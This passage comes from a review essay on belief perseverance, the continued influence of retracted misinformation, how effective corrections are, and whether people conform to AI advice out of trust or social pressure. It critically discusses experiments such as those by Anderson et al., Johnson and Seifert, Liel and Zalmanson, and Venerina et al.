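Pronin and colleagues therefore ran another study, with 64 Stanford students, in which the judges could read the other person's thoughts. Half the students wrote down all their thoughts while considering three political proposals, each supposedly backed by one party and opposed by the other. On average, they voted with their own party on 2.38 of the three. The other students each received one voter's record, including the thoughts. Voters rated their party's influence on them at 3.97 out of 7, while the readers rated it at 4.84. Voters who had written down more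 thoughts about their party also rated its influence higher, but the readers' ratings showed no such pattern, so the readers did not rely on the thoughts even when they had access to them.

Neither study shows whose ratings were right. The Princeton students agreed with the panel on 10.55 of the 18 proposals, compared with the 9 expected by chance. If the panel backed about half the proposals, its support made a student roughly 17 percentage points more likely to vote in favour. This effect is real but modest, and nobody can say which rating out of 7 would match it. The students may have been fairly accurate about themselves and too suspicious of the other participant.

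Comparisons with an average are better evidence, because students as a group can't be less influenced than the average student. Pronin and colleagues asked 40 Princeton students who owned an iPod how much social influence had affected their purchase, on a scale from 1 to 9 where 5 meant as much as the average student. The mean rating was 3.30. It hardly differed between students who had read that such influence is good and those who had read that it is bad, which suggests that people aren't only protecting their self-image.

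Plowman (2020), in *Do People Really Think They are Alone in a Crowd of Sheep?*, repeated this study with 287 students at Appalachian State University, asking about iPhones. She wanted to check whether people rate any individual as less conforming than a group. Students rated themselves as less conforming than the average student, at 3.56 on a scale where 4 meant "about the same", but rated a close friend at 4.01. The bias therefore seems specific to oneself, at least for buying a phone.

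Pride does play some part. In another of Pronin and colleagues' studies, students compared themselves with the average student on 16 kinds of influence, from copying a companion's gestures to taking political views from the media. They denied an influence more if it was undesirable, and also if it was unlikely to be conscious. The two effects were about the same size and only just reached statistical significance.

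These findings suggest why informational influence is easy to miss. If a panel's support makes the arguments for a proposal seem better, a student looking back on her vote will remember good arguments. Students rated the proposals' contents, at 5.68, as a much stronger influence than the panel, and they may have been honestly reporting what they were thinking about. Someone who decides to go along with a group to avoid embarrassment is more likely to remember deciding, although even Asch's participants underestimated how often they had gone against their first choice. Pronin and colleagues didn't separate the two motives, so their studies can't confirm that people notice normative influence more easily.

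### Two counter-cases

People resist ordinary advice even when nobody threatens their freedom to ignore it, through the egocentric discounting that Mercier and Morin described. So the claim that people resist information less than pressure is false as a general rule, and someone who has accepted a belief may have doubted it a good deal first.

With social norms, by contrast, people can fail to notice something that looks like pressure. Nolan, Schultz and colleagues (2008), in *Normative Social Influence is Underdetected*, first surveyed 810 Californians about why they saved energy at home. Respondents rated protecting the environment as their most important reason and other people's efforts as the least. Yet how much they tried to save correlated more strongly with how much they thought their neighbours did (0.45) than with how much they thought saving energy would help the environment (0.06).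 The survey couldn't show that the neighbours had influenced them, because people who save energy might just assume that everyone else does too.

Nolan and colleagues then ran an experiment in San Marcos, California. They hung messages on front doors encouraging residents to save energy, for example by using fans instead of air conditioning. Some households read that most of their neighbours already did this. Others read about saving money, protecting the environment or helping society, and a control group received only the practical tip. The researchers read the electricity meters and later asked residents how much the messages had motivated them.

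While the messages were arriving, households that read about their neighbours used about 8 per cent less energy than the rest, 12.97 kilowatt-hours a day compared with 14.17, after allowing for earlier use. But they gave their messages the lowest rating for motivation, 1.76 on a scale from 1 to 4. Households that read about the environment gave theirs 2.07.

The evidence for this mismatch is thinner than the paper's title implies. Only 46 of the households that read about their neighbours had usable meter readings. Their motivation rating was not significantly lower than the control group's. A month after the last message, the difference in energy use was no longer significant either, so influence that goes unnoticed may not last.

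This also may not have been normative influence in Deutsch and Gerard's sense. Nolan and colleagues used "normative" for information about what most people do. Neighbours can't see whether a resident is using a fan in her living room, and she may take their habits as evidence that fans work well enough. If so, the residents failed to notice an informational influence, as the hypothesis would predict. They may instead have felt that they ought to do their share, even though nobody was watching. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

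The messages were plainly attempts to persuade. One described using fans as "Your Community's Popular Choice!", a slogan like Walmart's, but it did not backfire. People may have recognised the attempt and seen no reason to object to it. Nolan and colleagues suspected that the message would have worked less well if residents had noticed its effect on them, because people often try to correct for influences they don't want. The hypothesis depends most on this claim, which their experiment did not test. Researchers could test it by telling some households beforehand how strongly such messages affect most people.

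### How much of the claim survives

The experiments support a narrower claim than the one about unconscious resistance. People often don't notice that others have shaped their views, and someone who thinks she reached a view by her own reasoning has no motive to drop it. This is probably more common when she has accepted the view than when she is knowingly going along with it, but acceptance doesn't guarantee it. She may still have an old attitude that returns when she is distracted, and she may have accepted the view only after discounting much of what she heard.

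Someone with no motive to drop a view may also have no motive to defend it. If the newcomer finds records that contradict her colleagues' estimate, she can change her mind without feeling attacked. Nothing in these studies suggests that having accepted the estimate would make her ignore the records.

News about the source is harder for her to use. Suppose the Princeton students had learned that the experimenters had invented the panel's positions. Many would probably have kept their votes, since they said they had voted on the contents of the proposals. They would have been right to keep most of those votes, because the panel had not changed them. But it had changed some, and the students could not have identified which ones by reviewing their reasons.

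## Why can a belief survive when its source is discredited?

Researchers have often told people that the evidence behind one of their beliefs was invented, and found that part of the belief remained. Psychologists call this belief perseverance. The best-tested explanation is that people think of their own reasons to believe what they are told, and keep those reasons after learning that the evidence was invented.

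### Reasons that outlive the evidence

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, reported two experiments with 60 high-school girls and 144 women undergraduates. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, a task that supposedly measured their sensitivity to other people. The experimenters told them that they had done well or badly, then later explained that this feedback had been random. Participants understood and accepted the explanation, but those told they had done well still rated their ability more highly, and expected to do better in future, than those told they had done badly. In the second experiment, observers who had seen the feedback given and heard the explanation also kept their impressions of the participants.

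A woman who hears that she is good at such a task can probably think of a reason, such as that her friends confide in her. They still confide in her after she learns that the score was fake. If she had heard that she was bad at it, she might have remembered a time when she misread someone.

In *Perseverance of Social Theories* (1980), Anderson, Lepper and Ross tested whether explaining a belief helps to preserve it. Stanford students read about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one, and saw how each had answered a test of willingness to take risks. The successful firefighter was the risk-taker for half the students and the cautious one for the other half. In the second of two experiments, some students then wrote an explanation of the link they had found. The experimenters admitted to most students that they had made up both cases and didn't know how risk-taking and success were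 really related. Finally, all the students gave their own opinions on this anonymously.

For one question, students estimated how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option on five new test items. The table shows the average difference in percentage points. A positive number means students expected good firefighters to take more risks.

| What happened after students read the cases | Successful man took risks | Successful man was cautious | Gap between the two groups |
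|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation written, cases not discredited | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| No explanation written, cases discredited | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |
| Explanation written, then cases discredited | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |

The gap would have been close to zero if students had returned to their original beliefs, but 45 per cent of it remained among students who had not written an explanation, and 84 per cent among those who had. On a broader question about the risk test as a whole, the figures were 48 and 67 per cent, and the effect of writing an explanation was not statistically significant.

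Each average comes from only ten students. The experiment also had no group that wrote an explanation without learning that the cases were fake, so writing may have made the belief stronger at the outset rather than harder to remove later.

In the first experiment, every student who read the cases wrote an explanation. Some only restated what the two men had chosen, while others gave a general reason, such as that a firefighter who avoids risks will stand by while people die. Students who gave a general reason kept more of their belief, as we would expect if the reason was supporting it. The second experiment showed only a weak, non-significant tendency in the same direction.

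None of the students doubted that the cases were fake, but they thought this had little to do with what real firefighters are like. One student who had read about a successful risk-taker worried about the other half of the experiment, because "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative".

The students' position is partly reasonable. Courage may well help a firefighter, and a made-up case can draw attention to a good argument. But students who had read the opposite case were just as ready to believe the opposite, so chance had decided which argument each student thought of. To correct for this, they would have had to look for the opposing argument. Anderson and colleagues suggested that prompting people to do so might help, but did not test this.

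Ross and colleagues tested a remedy they called process debriefing. The experimenters told participants that the feedback was random and explained how false impressions can persist even after people learn this. This was generally enough to remove participants' mistaken views of themselves. It gave them a reason to distrust the explanations they had thought of, which the ordinary debriefing had not challenged. However, some may have stopped reporting the impression because they now knew that the experimenters considered it a mistake.

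Participants in these studies learned about firefighters from case studies and about their own ability from an experimenter, so the studies did not test conformity. But people who accept a group's judgement may also think of reasons for it, as the newcomer did when she noticed that the design was already finished. *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) combined the results of earlier misinformation experiments and similarly found that false beliefs persisted more strongly after a correction if people had generated reasons to support them.

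### When people remember the retraction

Retracted information can also affect people's reasoning when they have had little time to build on it. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. *Memory and Discredited Information* (Johnson and Seifert, 1992) describes an experiment in which 64 students read 13 short messages about a warehouse fire. Most of them read in the fifth message that there were cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders in a storage closet, and later read a retraction stating that the closet had been empty. Some students read the retraction immediately, as message 6, and others as message 12. A control group read from the start that the closet was empty.

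The students then answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions. On average, the control group referred to paint or gas cylinders 1.0 times, students who had read the late retraction 2.7 times, and those who had read the immediate one 3.5 times. The difference between the two retraction groups was not significant. Yet every student in the late group and 91 per cent of those in the immediate group remembered the retraction. Leaving out those who had forgotten it did not change the pattern of results.

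Johnson and Seifert wanted to know when the error occurs. Readers might draw conclusions from the paint and gas before the retraction, then fail to find and remove all of those conclusions. If so, an immediate retraction should work better, because it leaves less time to draw them. An immediate retraction worked no better, and Johnson and Seifert found the same in the experiments in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994). They concluded that people can also return to a claim after its retraction, when they need it to explain something.

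This would explain why the claim's role in the story matters. In another experiment, Johnson and Seifert found that readers used discredited information when it had explained what happened, but not when the story had mentioned the same thing only in passing. A reader who believes that the closet was empty still has to explain the explosions and toxic fumes, and the retraction offers no other cause.

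Some of these answers may have been sensible. The explosions and fumes are evidence that something like gas cylinders was in the building, and the retraction came from an investigator whose earlier report had just turned out to be wrong. Asking what could have caused an explosion also invites students to suggest possibilities as well as state beliefs. Johnson and Seifert checked whether students remembered the retraction, but not whether they believed it. Anderson and colleagues' evidence is stronger here, because they asked students about their beliefs and checked that they accepted the debriefing.

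Gordon, Quadflieg and colleagues, in *Keeping Track of 'Alternative Facts'*, looked for signs that people keep both versions of a story in memory. Participants in a brain scanner played a newspaper editor. For example, they might read that an aircraft had been evacuated because of a broken tail fin, then see a fact-checked version that blamed a detached engine. A few seconds later, they decided whether a photograph matched the checked version. They found it particularly hard to reject a picture of the original, mistaken cause. Such pictures also produced more activity in some brain areas than pictures that matched neither version.

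Gordon and colleagues found little evidence that people took in corrections differently from confirmations. They concluded that participants had stored the correction in memory alongside the mistake, so the two competed when participants saw the photograph. But being slow to reject a photograph is a small error compared with still believing that a tail fin broke.

### How much a correction achieves

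Reviews of these experiments have found that corrections usually reduce a false belief without eliminating it, but their estimates of how much belief remains differ greatly. In Chan, Jones and colleagues' analysis, which covered 6,878 people, corrections reduced belief by 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations. People who had received a correction still believed the misinformation more than people who had never seen it, by 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 people and found a much smaller remaining effect. The correlation was 0.05, equivalent to about a tenth of a standard deviation, and was only just statistically significant.

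A later analysis by Chan and Albarracín (2023) seemed to show that corrections of misinformation about science don't work. After they fixed some coding errors, the average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, which was not significant. But Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) objected in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that this figure combined two different effects. Chan and Albarracín had counted as positive how far a correction reduces belief, and as negative how much belief remains above its original level.

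Suppose a false story raises belief in a claim from 20 to 60 on a 100-point scale, and a correction lowers it to 40. The correction's effect is −20 and the story's remaining effect is +20, so the two average to zero even though the correction undid half the damage. Simmons (2025) analysed the two effects separately in *Meaningless Means #4* and found that corrections reduced belief by 0.48 standard deviations, while 0.39 standard deviations of the misinformation's effect remained.

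Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, answered that they had never claimed corrections had no effect. Their combined figure was meant to show whether correction outweighed persistence, and they put the correction effect alone at 0.39. They also cautioned that the separate averages for correction and persistence might both be too high. The pattern of results suggested that researchers who study correction may not publish experiments in which it fails, and that those who study persistence may not publish experiments in which little persists.

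Simmons's figures support the conclusion that a correction can reduce a false belief without removing it entirely. They do not show that corrections remove slightly more than half of the belief, because only 28 per cent of the experiments measured both effects, so the two averages come largely from different studies. Simmons also warned against citing any of these numbers, because the experiments are too different to average.

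Retracted information does not always have a clear lasting effect. *Did he or didn't he?* reports three experiments on whether retracted information about a person continues to affect how people see them. Together, they gave no conclusive evidence that it affected how much participants liked the person or the conclusions they drew. Ross and colleagues had found that impressions of people persisted, but their observers had watched someone appear to succeed or fail. The newer estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

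### Forgetting where a belief came from

Participants in these experiments usually heard that the information was false soon after receiving it, and they knew which information the experimenters meant. Outside the laboratory, a correction may arrive months later, when people no longer connect the belief with its source. Someone who believes a food is dangerous but has forgotten that she learned this from a particular website has no reason to reconsider when the website turns out to be a hoax.

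Psychologists use the term "source monitoring" for working out where a memory came from. People can remember a claim and its source separately, so they can forget the source but keep the claim. *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure* explains how this could lead people to accept a false claim. Repetition makes the claim more familiar and easier to process, and people who can't recall where they met it or that it was false may accept it because it is familiar.

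In eyewitness experiments, people see an event and then read an account of it that includes false details. Even when experimenters warn them about the account and ask them to report separately what they saw and what they read, they sometimes claim to have seen a detail that they only read. The warning discredits the account, but people can't properly apply that warning to a detail they wrongly remember seeing.

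Familiarity also affects belief in claims that were never corrected. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 182 studies, with 31,184 participants, on the tendency to rate statements as truer after seeing them before. Someone whose group often repeats a view may therefore start to find it more plausible, even if she has forgotten who said it and learned nothing new about it.

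Corrections can fade from memory. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) reports an experiment in which simple reminders made the effects of corrections last significantly longer. If people forget a correction sooner than the claim it corrected, the claim could regain some of its influence without anyone defending it.

Forgetting the source may help explain the process Kelman described, in which an opinion gradually becomes independent of the person it came from. But it can't explain perseverance in Anderson and colleagues' experiments, because the students had just read about the firefighters and could describe the debriefing accurately. The students' own explanations are a more likely cause of perseverance in those experiments.

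### What it takes to remove an influence

In 1994, the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke used the term "mental contamination" for unconscious or uncontrollable mental processing that leads to an unwanted judgement, emotion or action. In their account, a person can correct a judgement only if she notices the influence, wants to correct it, knows its direction and size, and is able to adjust her response. Stafford (2016) redrew their diagram of these steps in *The process of mental contamination and mental correction*.

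If the newcomer said six weeks only to fit in, she meets most of these conditions when she learns that her colleagues were thinking of a different project. She knows they influenced her answer and she would otherwise have said ten weeks, though she may still not want to contradict them.

Correction is harder if she came to believe the estimate, partly because, like the Princeton students, she may remember only the arguments and not notice her colleagues' influence.

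She may also see no need to correct anything. The students Anderson and colleagues studied knew exactly which information was false, but most of what they now believed seemed to them to be about firefighters in general. The newcomer can admit that her colleagues led her to consider six weeks and still think it is the right answer because the design is finished. Of the conditions for correction, internalised conformity most directly blocks seeing a need for it, since a view that seems correct doesn't feel like contamination.

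If she wants to correct her estimate, she probably knows to raise it, because her colleagues' figure was lower than her own. People can get even the direction wrong, like the man in Sherif's experiment who thought a confederate had pushed his estimates the opposite way. It is harder to judge how far to raise it, because she needs some record of what she thought before and what has changed her mind since. Without one, she might go from six weeks to seven when she should return to ten, or overshoot and say fourteen.

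The last condition depends on the kind of judgement. The newcomer can write down a different number whenever she likes. A student in Hood and Sherif's dark room could have changed the distance he reported, but he couldn't have decided to see the light move further. Similarly, people who learn that someone misled them can't restore a memory they have lost, and can only give less weight to the one they have now.

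Making people aware of an influence may therefore not remove it. Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010) quotes Wilson and Brekke's survey of studies in which researchers had warned people about biasing information or drawn their attention to it. In some studies awareness eliminated the bias, and in others people corrected too little. We would expect these mixed results if a warning helps people notice an influence but leaves them to guess its size. According to *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), a warning that explained the continued influence effect in detail, given in advance, reduced people's reliance on retracted information but didn't end it.

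### What predicts recovery

Whether people recover from a misleading influence may depend partly on what happened in their brains when they first encountered it. Edelson, Dudai and colleagues studied this with brain scans in *Brain substrates of recovery from misleading influence* (2014). The study followed up their experiment on memories of a film, in which 40.8 per cent of the errors that participants had made under a group's influence persisted after they learned that the group's answers were random.

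During the original influence, the amygdala sometimes seemed to alter how the hippocampus represented a memory. When this happened, the anterior-lateral prefrontal cortex, a region towards the front and side of the brain, was later less active. Edelson and colleagues interpreted activity in this region as a sign that participants were correcting the error, and proposed that a stronger initial effect on memory reduces this corrective activity later.

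If they are right, some corrections fail because the person's original memory has already changed. She may want to ignore the group but no longer have an accurate memory to rely on. This differs from Anderson and colleagues' account, in which people keep a belief because they have found a reason for it. Someone trying to recall a detail from a film may have no such reason.

The model is based on correlations, so it doesn't show that the amygdala's response prevented recovery. A memory that was already weak might have been easier to influence and harder to recover. The scans also don't show why participants accepted the group's answers.

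### Evidence against the belief itself

Ross and Anderson's experiments tested only what happens when a belief's source is discredited. A student could accept everything she heard in the debriefing and still think that good firefighters take risks. She might have given up that belief if she had then seen the records of a thousand real firefighters.

Studies of misinformation often combine withdrawing a claim with giving evidence against it, so the reviews can't show how well each kind of correction works alone. In the warehouse story, for example, the investigator withdrew his earlier report and also stated that the closet had been empty. But according to *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, retractions, which only state that the original information was wrong, work less well than refutations, which also explain why. A refutation can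 supply a new explanation to replace the one that was withdrawn.

Detailed corrections may have a drawback, though. In the analysis by Chan, Jones and colleagues, more detailed corrections were associated with a larger reduction in belief, but also with more persistence. These are correlations across experiments, and researchers may have written the most detailed corrections for the beliefs that were hardest to change.

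The best evidence that people can give up beliefs they are sure of comes from research on general knowledge. In *Neural Correlates of People's Hypercorrection of Their False Beliefs*, Metcalfe, Butterfield and colleagues (2012) describe the counterintuitive hypercorrection effect, in which people who are very confident in a wrong answer to a factual question are especially likely to correct it after learning the right one.

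This supports the idea that people can easily revise a belief they hold for evidential reasons. But most people don't care much whether they were right about a capital city, and have little reason to doubt the experimenter's answer. In effect, they replace one piece of accepted information with another from a better source. The experimenters also hadn't planted the mistakes in this research through social influence.

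Corrections tend to work less well when a belief is tied to a group. Several papers quoted in Chan and Albarracín's reply cite their analysis as finding that misinformation is harder to correct on politically polarised topics. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they fitted the audience's worldview. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, reports mixed evidence on whether health misinformation is easier to correct than political misinformation. It mentions the proposal that health misinformation may be easier to correct because beliefs involving political identity are especially resistant to change.

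People may reject a correction because they distrust its source rather than out of loyalty to a group. In *When scientific sources fail to convince*, Lande-Brenner, Ecker and Mayo (2026) ran three experiments using a simulated WhatsApp conversation about false claims about COVID-19 vaccines. A correction that cited scientific sources backfired in early 2021 and had no effect on vaccine sceptics in 2024. For someone who thinks scientists are unreliable on vaccines, such a citation is weak evidence. Encouraging people to think in terms of evidence made the corrections more effective, which would be surprising if they had cared only about belonging.

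Beliefs about politics and vaccines also differ from trivia in many ways. People have often held them for years and heard many arguments for them, so a single correction should have less effect even if they are reasoning well. Anderson and colleagues similarly argued that when several independent sources support a belief, it can be sensible to keep it after one piece of evidence fails.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving two groups the same new false belief. One group would hear it from an expert, and the other would learn that people like themselves generally accepted it. Both would then see the same contrary evidence from a source they trusted. Kelman's theory predicts that the first group would give up the belief more readily. It also predicts that the second group would change their minds if they learned that people like themselves no longer held the belief, even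 without new evidence about whether it was true.

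## Do people follow AI because they trust it or because they feel pressure?

People seem to follow AI mainly because they think it is right, although some also feel uncomfortable contradicting it. As with human influence, the motive affects which kind of correction should work.

The clearest case of trust without pressure is the infallible measuring instrument that Deutsch and Gerard imagined in 1955. They thought its influence could be normative only "in the most indirect sense".

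Unlike with that instrument, people often don't know how accurate a modern AI is on the task in front of them, so they have less reason to trust it completely. Many AI systems also talk. In 2000, the researchers Nass and Moon argued that people apply social rules to computers even while knowing that computers have no feelings. If so, people may hesitate to contradict a chatbot, much as they would with a person.

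The pressure to follow an AI can also come from other people. Suppose the six-week estimate had come from the company's planning software. The newcomer might accept it because the software has usually been right, or she might repeat it because her manager paid for the software and expects staff to use it. The second motive is normative, but the pressure comes from her manager rather than the software.

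### Wrong advice on easy tasks

The main evidence for pressure comes from *Turning Off Your Better Judgment* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2025), which reports four studies with 1,445 crowd-workers, people who do small paid tasks online. The workers could classify the images perfectly without help, but many still followed the AI's recommendations when they were wrong. In an earlier version, *Turning Off Your Better Judgement* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2023), which covered three studies and 1,085 workers, workers followed wrong recommendations on between 8.8 and 26.5 per cent of tasks. These rates are lower than Asch's 36.8 per cent, but Asch's participants sat in a room with a unanimous group.

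Workers followed the AI's recommendations more often than identical ones from humans. In the project's first experiments, reported in *What If an AI Told You That 2 + 2 Is 5?*, Liel and Zalmanson (2020) likewise found that wrong advice from an AI was persuasive even compared with advice that seemed to come from a crowd.

Liel and Zalmanson proposed that workers feel normative pressure because workplaces and society treat algorithms as legitimate authorities. They measured this pressure as discomfort at disagreeing with the AI. In a mediation analysis, which checks how far one variable statistically accounts for the link between two others, this discomfort accounted for only part of the workers' reliance on wrong advice.

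Discomfort isn't always a sign of normative pressure, though. A worker who sees one thing in a picture while the AI reports another may feel uneasy because she wonders what she has missed. Many of Asch's participants doubted their own eyes in this way. Something else may also have made workers both uncomfortable and more likely to follow the AI, and a mediation analysis can't rule that out. Varying the pressure itself would be more convincing, for example by assuring some workers that nobody would compare their answers with the AI's.

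Workers conformed less when they thought their decisions would have a large effect on real life. Baron and colleagues similarly found that a prize for accuracy reduced conformity on their easy eyewitness task. If the workers had followed the AI only because they thought it was right, higher stakes would have given them no reason to follow it less. But their other motive may have been to save effort, rather than to relieve pressure. Accepting a recommendation takes less attention than examining a picture, and people are probably less willing to skip the examination when a mistake could hurt someone. A worker who skips it hasn't yielded to pressure or weighed the evidence, and may correct the mistake as soon as she looks at the picture properly.

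### Moral dilemmas in public and in private

A more direct test of pressure is to compare what people say aloud with what they write privately. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) did this with 165 people and 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several.

The researchers divided the participants into four groups of about 41. The control group answered without any influence. In the second group, each participant joined a video call with six confederates, who all gave the same scripted answers, and the participant spoke third from last. The other two groups heard from what they thought was an independent AI system, but was actually a hidden assistant playing recorded messages in a robotic voice. The "AI" gave one of these groups only its answer, and gave the other a sentence or two of justification as well, such as that one option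 would preserve more lives. On the 12 critical trials, the confederates or the "AI" chose an answer that went against common moral views. Participants answered aloud each time, then entered their answer on an individual form.

| Source of influence | Conformity index (lower means more conformity) | Spoken answers that differed from the form |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 1.12 | 56.15% |
| AI with reasons | 1.23 | 2.6% |
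| AI without reasons | 1.56 | 0.8% |

The AI that gave reasons and the human majority did not differ significantly on the conformity index, and both had more influence than the AI that gave no reasons. Venerina and colleagues concluded that people had merely complied with the human majority, whereas those who heard the AI's reasons had "genuinely updated their moral judgements". They suggested that this kind of change may last beyond the conversation.

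The difference between 56 and 3 per cent doesn't by itself show that the AI persuaded people, because people who never changed their minds also give the same answer in public and in private. The gap was smallest in the group that heard no reasons from the AI, and Venerina and colleagues think that group mostly kept its own opinions. So the 2.6 per cent is evidence of private acceptance only if the AI's reasons changed people's answers, and we have to rely on the conformity index to tell whether they did.

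The description of the index is contradictory. Venerina and colleagues describe it as the average distance from "predicted" answers, which they took from the control group. But they chose the scripted answers to oppose the control group's, so a participant who stayed close to the control group would have resisted the script, and a low score would mean less conformity, not more. They probably measured the distance from the scripted answers instead, since the large gap in the human group suggests that the confederates did change what people said. Using the percentage of conforming answers, which they named as their main measure, would have avoided the problem.

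It is also unclear which way the AI pushed people. The methods section describes the scripted answers as following moral rules rather than counting lives, but the discussion section describes the AI as moving people towards counting lives.

The gap of 56.15 per cent is surprisingly large as well. If it covers all 18 dilemmas and people changed their answers only on critical trials, they reversed about 84 per cent of their critical answers. If it covers critical trials alone, they reversed more than half. Either way, they conformed in public much more often than Asch's participants did. The human group's mood worsened no more than the other groups', and its members did not find the task more demanding, even though that much hidden disagreement should be unpleasant and one of them mentioned "fear of judgement".

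The individual form also probably removed less pressure in the AI groups. It hid people's answers from the six confederates, but not from the experimenters. People in the AI groups had no other participants to impress, so any pressure they felt probably came from the experimenters, who had introduced the AI and might seem to expect people to take it seriously. A small gap therefore doesn't rule out normative influence in these groups, although at least one participant who heard the AI without reasons felt no pressure: "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

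The most useful comparison is between the two AI groups, because both heard from an AI but only one heard reasons. Reasons moved the index by about 0.8 standard deviations. This looks like informational influence, since a person can assess a reason on its merits. One participant had thought an option categorically wrong until the AI pointed out that everyone involved had been in the same position. Zhong and colleagues cite earlier findings that people conform to language models specifically when the models give a rationale.

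But none of the confederates gave reasons, so the experiment doesn't show that an AI's reasons work better than a person's. If the confederates had given the same reasons as the AI, they might have changed people's private answers just as much. The number of sources also differed, with six people in the human group and only one AI in each of the AI groups.

Venerina and colleagues also did not test whether the new judgements lasted. When they told participants afterwards that the AI had been a simulation, they could have asked for the answers again to see how discrediting the source affected them. People who had been persuaded by a reason might well have kept that reason, as Anderson and colleagues' students kept their explanations of why good firefighters take risks.

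### When humans and AI are equally accurate

People may reasonably trust an AI more than a person on some tasks and less on others. To separate trust from pressure, researchers can describe a human and an AI as equally accurate and see whether people still treat them differently.

Zhong and colleagues did this in their diagnosis task, where every source was right two-thirds of the time. Participants became more confident as the evidence grew, at a similar rate for human and AI advice. The researchers tested whether the rates were equivalent, but with 60 participants they could rule out only a large difference.

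Participants still followed human advisers slightly more often than AI advisers. When an adviser supported the diagnosis that the patient's symptom suggested, participants chose that diagnosis 84 per cent of the time if the adviser was human and 78 per cent if it was an AI. The gap was wider when the evidence was evenly balanced (69 and 57 per cent), and there was no gap when the evidence was strongest (89 per cent for both). Zhong and colleagues tentatively read the human advantage as normative influence. It disappeared in their second study, where accuracy varied between sources.

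*In search of a Goldilocks zone for credible AI* (Allan, Oren and colleagues, 2021) found that people adjust their trust in humans and AI in much the same way. Participants looked at household scenes for 30 seconds or two minutes, then answered questions about them after seeing the answers of an AI or a human partner. They conformed more to a partner supposedly right eight times out of ten than to one supposedly right six times out of ten. In a second experiment, they conformed more to answers the partner had marked as likely correct. Both patterns were similar for humans and AI.

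This is what informational influence predicts, since people gave more weight to sources that seemed more reliable. It doesn't mean their trust was deserved, because in both experiments the partner's answers were right only half the time and so were worthless as evidence. In the first experiment, participants also rated their own memory as less reliable when they compared it with an AI's than with a person's, although the two partners were equally inaccurate.

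Research on robots supports the same conclusion. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, a study of how students respond to a robot's wrong solution to a mathematics problem, reviews experiments that separated the two motives. In those experiments, normative influence was more common with humans, while informational influence was similar for computers, robots and humans. Adults resisted robots in many studies, whereas children under ten tended to conform to them. Edelson and colleagues' memory experiment is consistent with these findings, since participants followed false answers from computers, but less often than false answers from people.

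Lee, Oh and Jeong (2026), in *Conforming to AI vs. humans*, looked for a social motive in another way. If people conform partly to gain acceptance, those who feel left out might conform more to other people. The researchers asked 354 adults in South Korea about their experiences of social exclusion, then had them make judgements before and after seeing four opinions. Everyone saw the same opinions, labelled with either common Korean names or the names and logos of well-known AI services.

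People who felt more excluded moved less towards the AI opinions, but feeling excluded was unrelated to how far people moved towards the human ones. Lee and colleagues tentatively concluded that people treat AI more as a source of information than as a companion. However, people showed no sign of following the human opinions for social reasons either, perhaps because they had little hope of befriending someone represented by a name and an icon. The clearest result was that people moved further towards opinions they found credible, whether those were attributed to AI or to humans.

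### Facts and matters of interpretation

Many researchers expect people to follow AI on questions with a measurable answer and other people on matters of taste or meaning. Two experiments by Riva, Aureli and Silvestrini seemed to confirm this. *People are more likely to conform to artificial intelligence in objective tasks* (Hedrih, 2023) describes both. In the first, 177 people saw pictures of 138 to 288 dots for seven seconds each and estimated the number. They then saw two more estimates, one labelled as an AI's and one as a person's. One was about 15 per cent too high and the other about 15 per cent too low. When people revised their estimates, they moved towards the AI's more often, and they said they thought the AI was more accurate.

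In the second experiment, 102 people saw pictures from the card game Dixit, each with two ideas that fitted it equally well. They preferred the idea that had supposedly come from a person. But when asked which source was more informative, about as many chose the AI as chose the human. People may have wanted to side with a fellow human without thinking that person knew better, or they may have trusted the human more without realising it.

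Lee and colleagues did not find the same reversal. They measured conformity with an index that compares how far a person was from the average of the four opinions before and after seeing them:

conformity = (distance before − distance after) / (distance before + distance after)

Someone who starts 4 points away and ends 2 points away scores 0.33, and someone who doesn't move scores 0. On average, people scored about 0.05 higher with AI opinions than with human ones, and about 0.11 higher on objective tasks than on subjective ones. The AI advantage did not differ significantly between the two kinds of task. In an exploratory comparison, it appeared clearly when people estimated how many shapes were in a picture, but not when they estimated the length of someone's arm or stride. Whether a task seems suited to a computer may therefore matter more than whether it has a measurable answer.

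We also can't identify the motive from differences between tasks. *Social Conformity to Bots* (2026) reports an experiment with 72 students at Heidelberg University. They answered 23 general-knowledge questions and gave their views on six statements about economic policy, then did so again after seeing the answers of three bots. The instructions clearly identified the bots as bots. The average conformity score was 63.4 per cent on the general-knowledge questions and 22.9 per cent on the policy statements. The first score depends on how often students switched to the bots' answer, and the second on how far they moved towards it along a five-point scale, so the two can't be compared directly.

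The researchers called the influence on policy views primarily normative, because policy questions have no correct answer. But people can treat others' opinions as evidence about policy too. A student who is unsure about a tax may take three matching answers as a sign that it has some merit. Students who had done badly on the quiz also changed their policy views more, which suggests that uncertainty played a part, though Deutsch and Gerard expected uncertainty to increase both kinds of influence.

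The bots also had nicknames, realistic faces and a short delay before each answer. When students later described the others in their group, about 90 per cent did not call them bots. Some may have forgotten they were bots, and others may have known but still responded to them socially. Either way, the experiment is a weak test of how people respond to something they are thinking of as a machine.

### When several AIs agree

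A group puts pressure on people partly because it is unanimous. If several AI systems agree, people might feel similar pressure, or they might only think the answer is more likely to be right.

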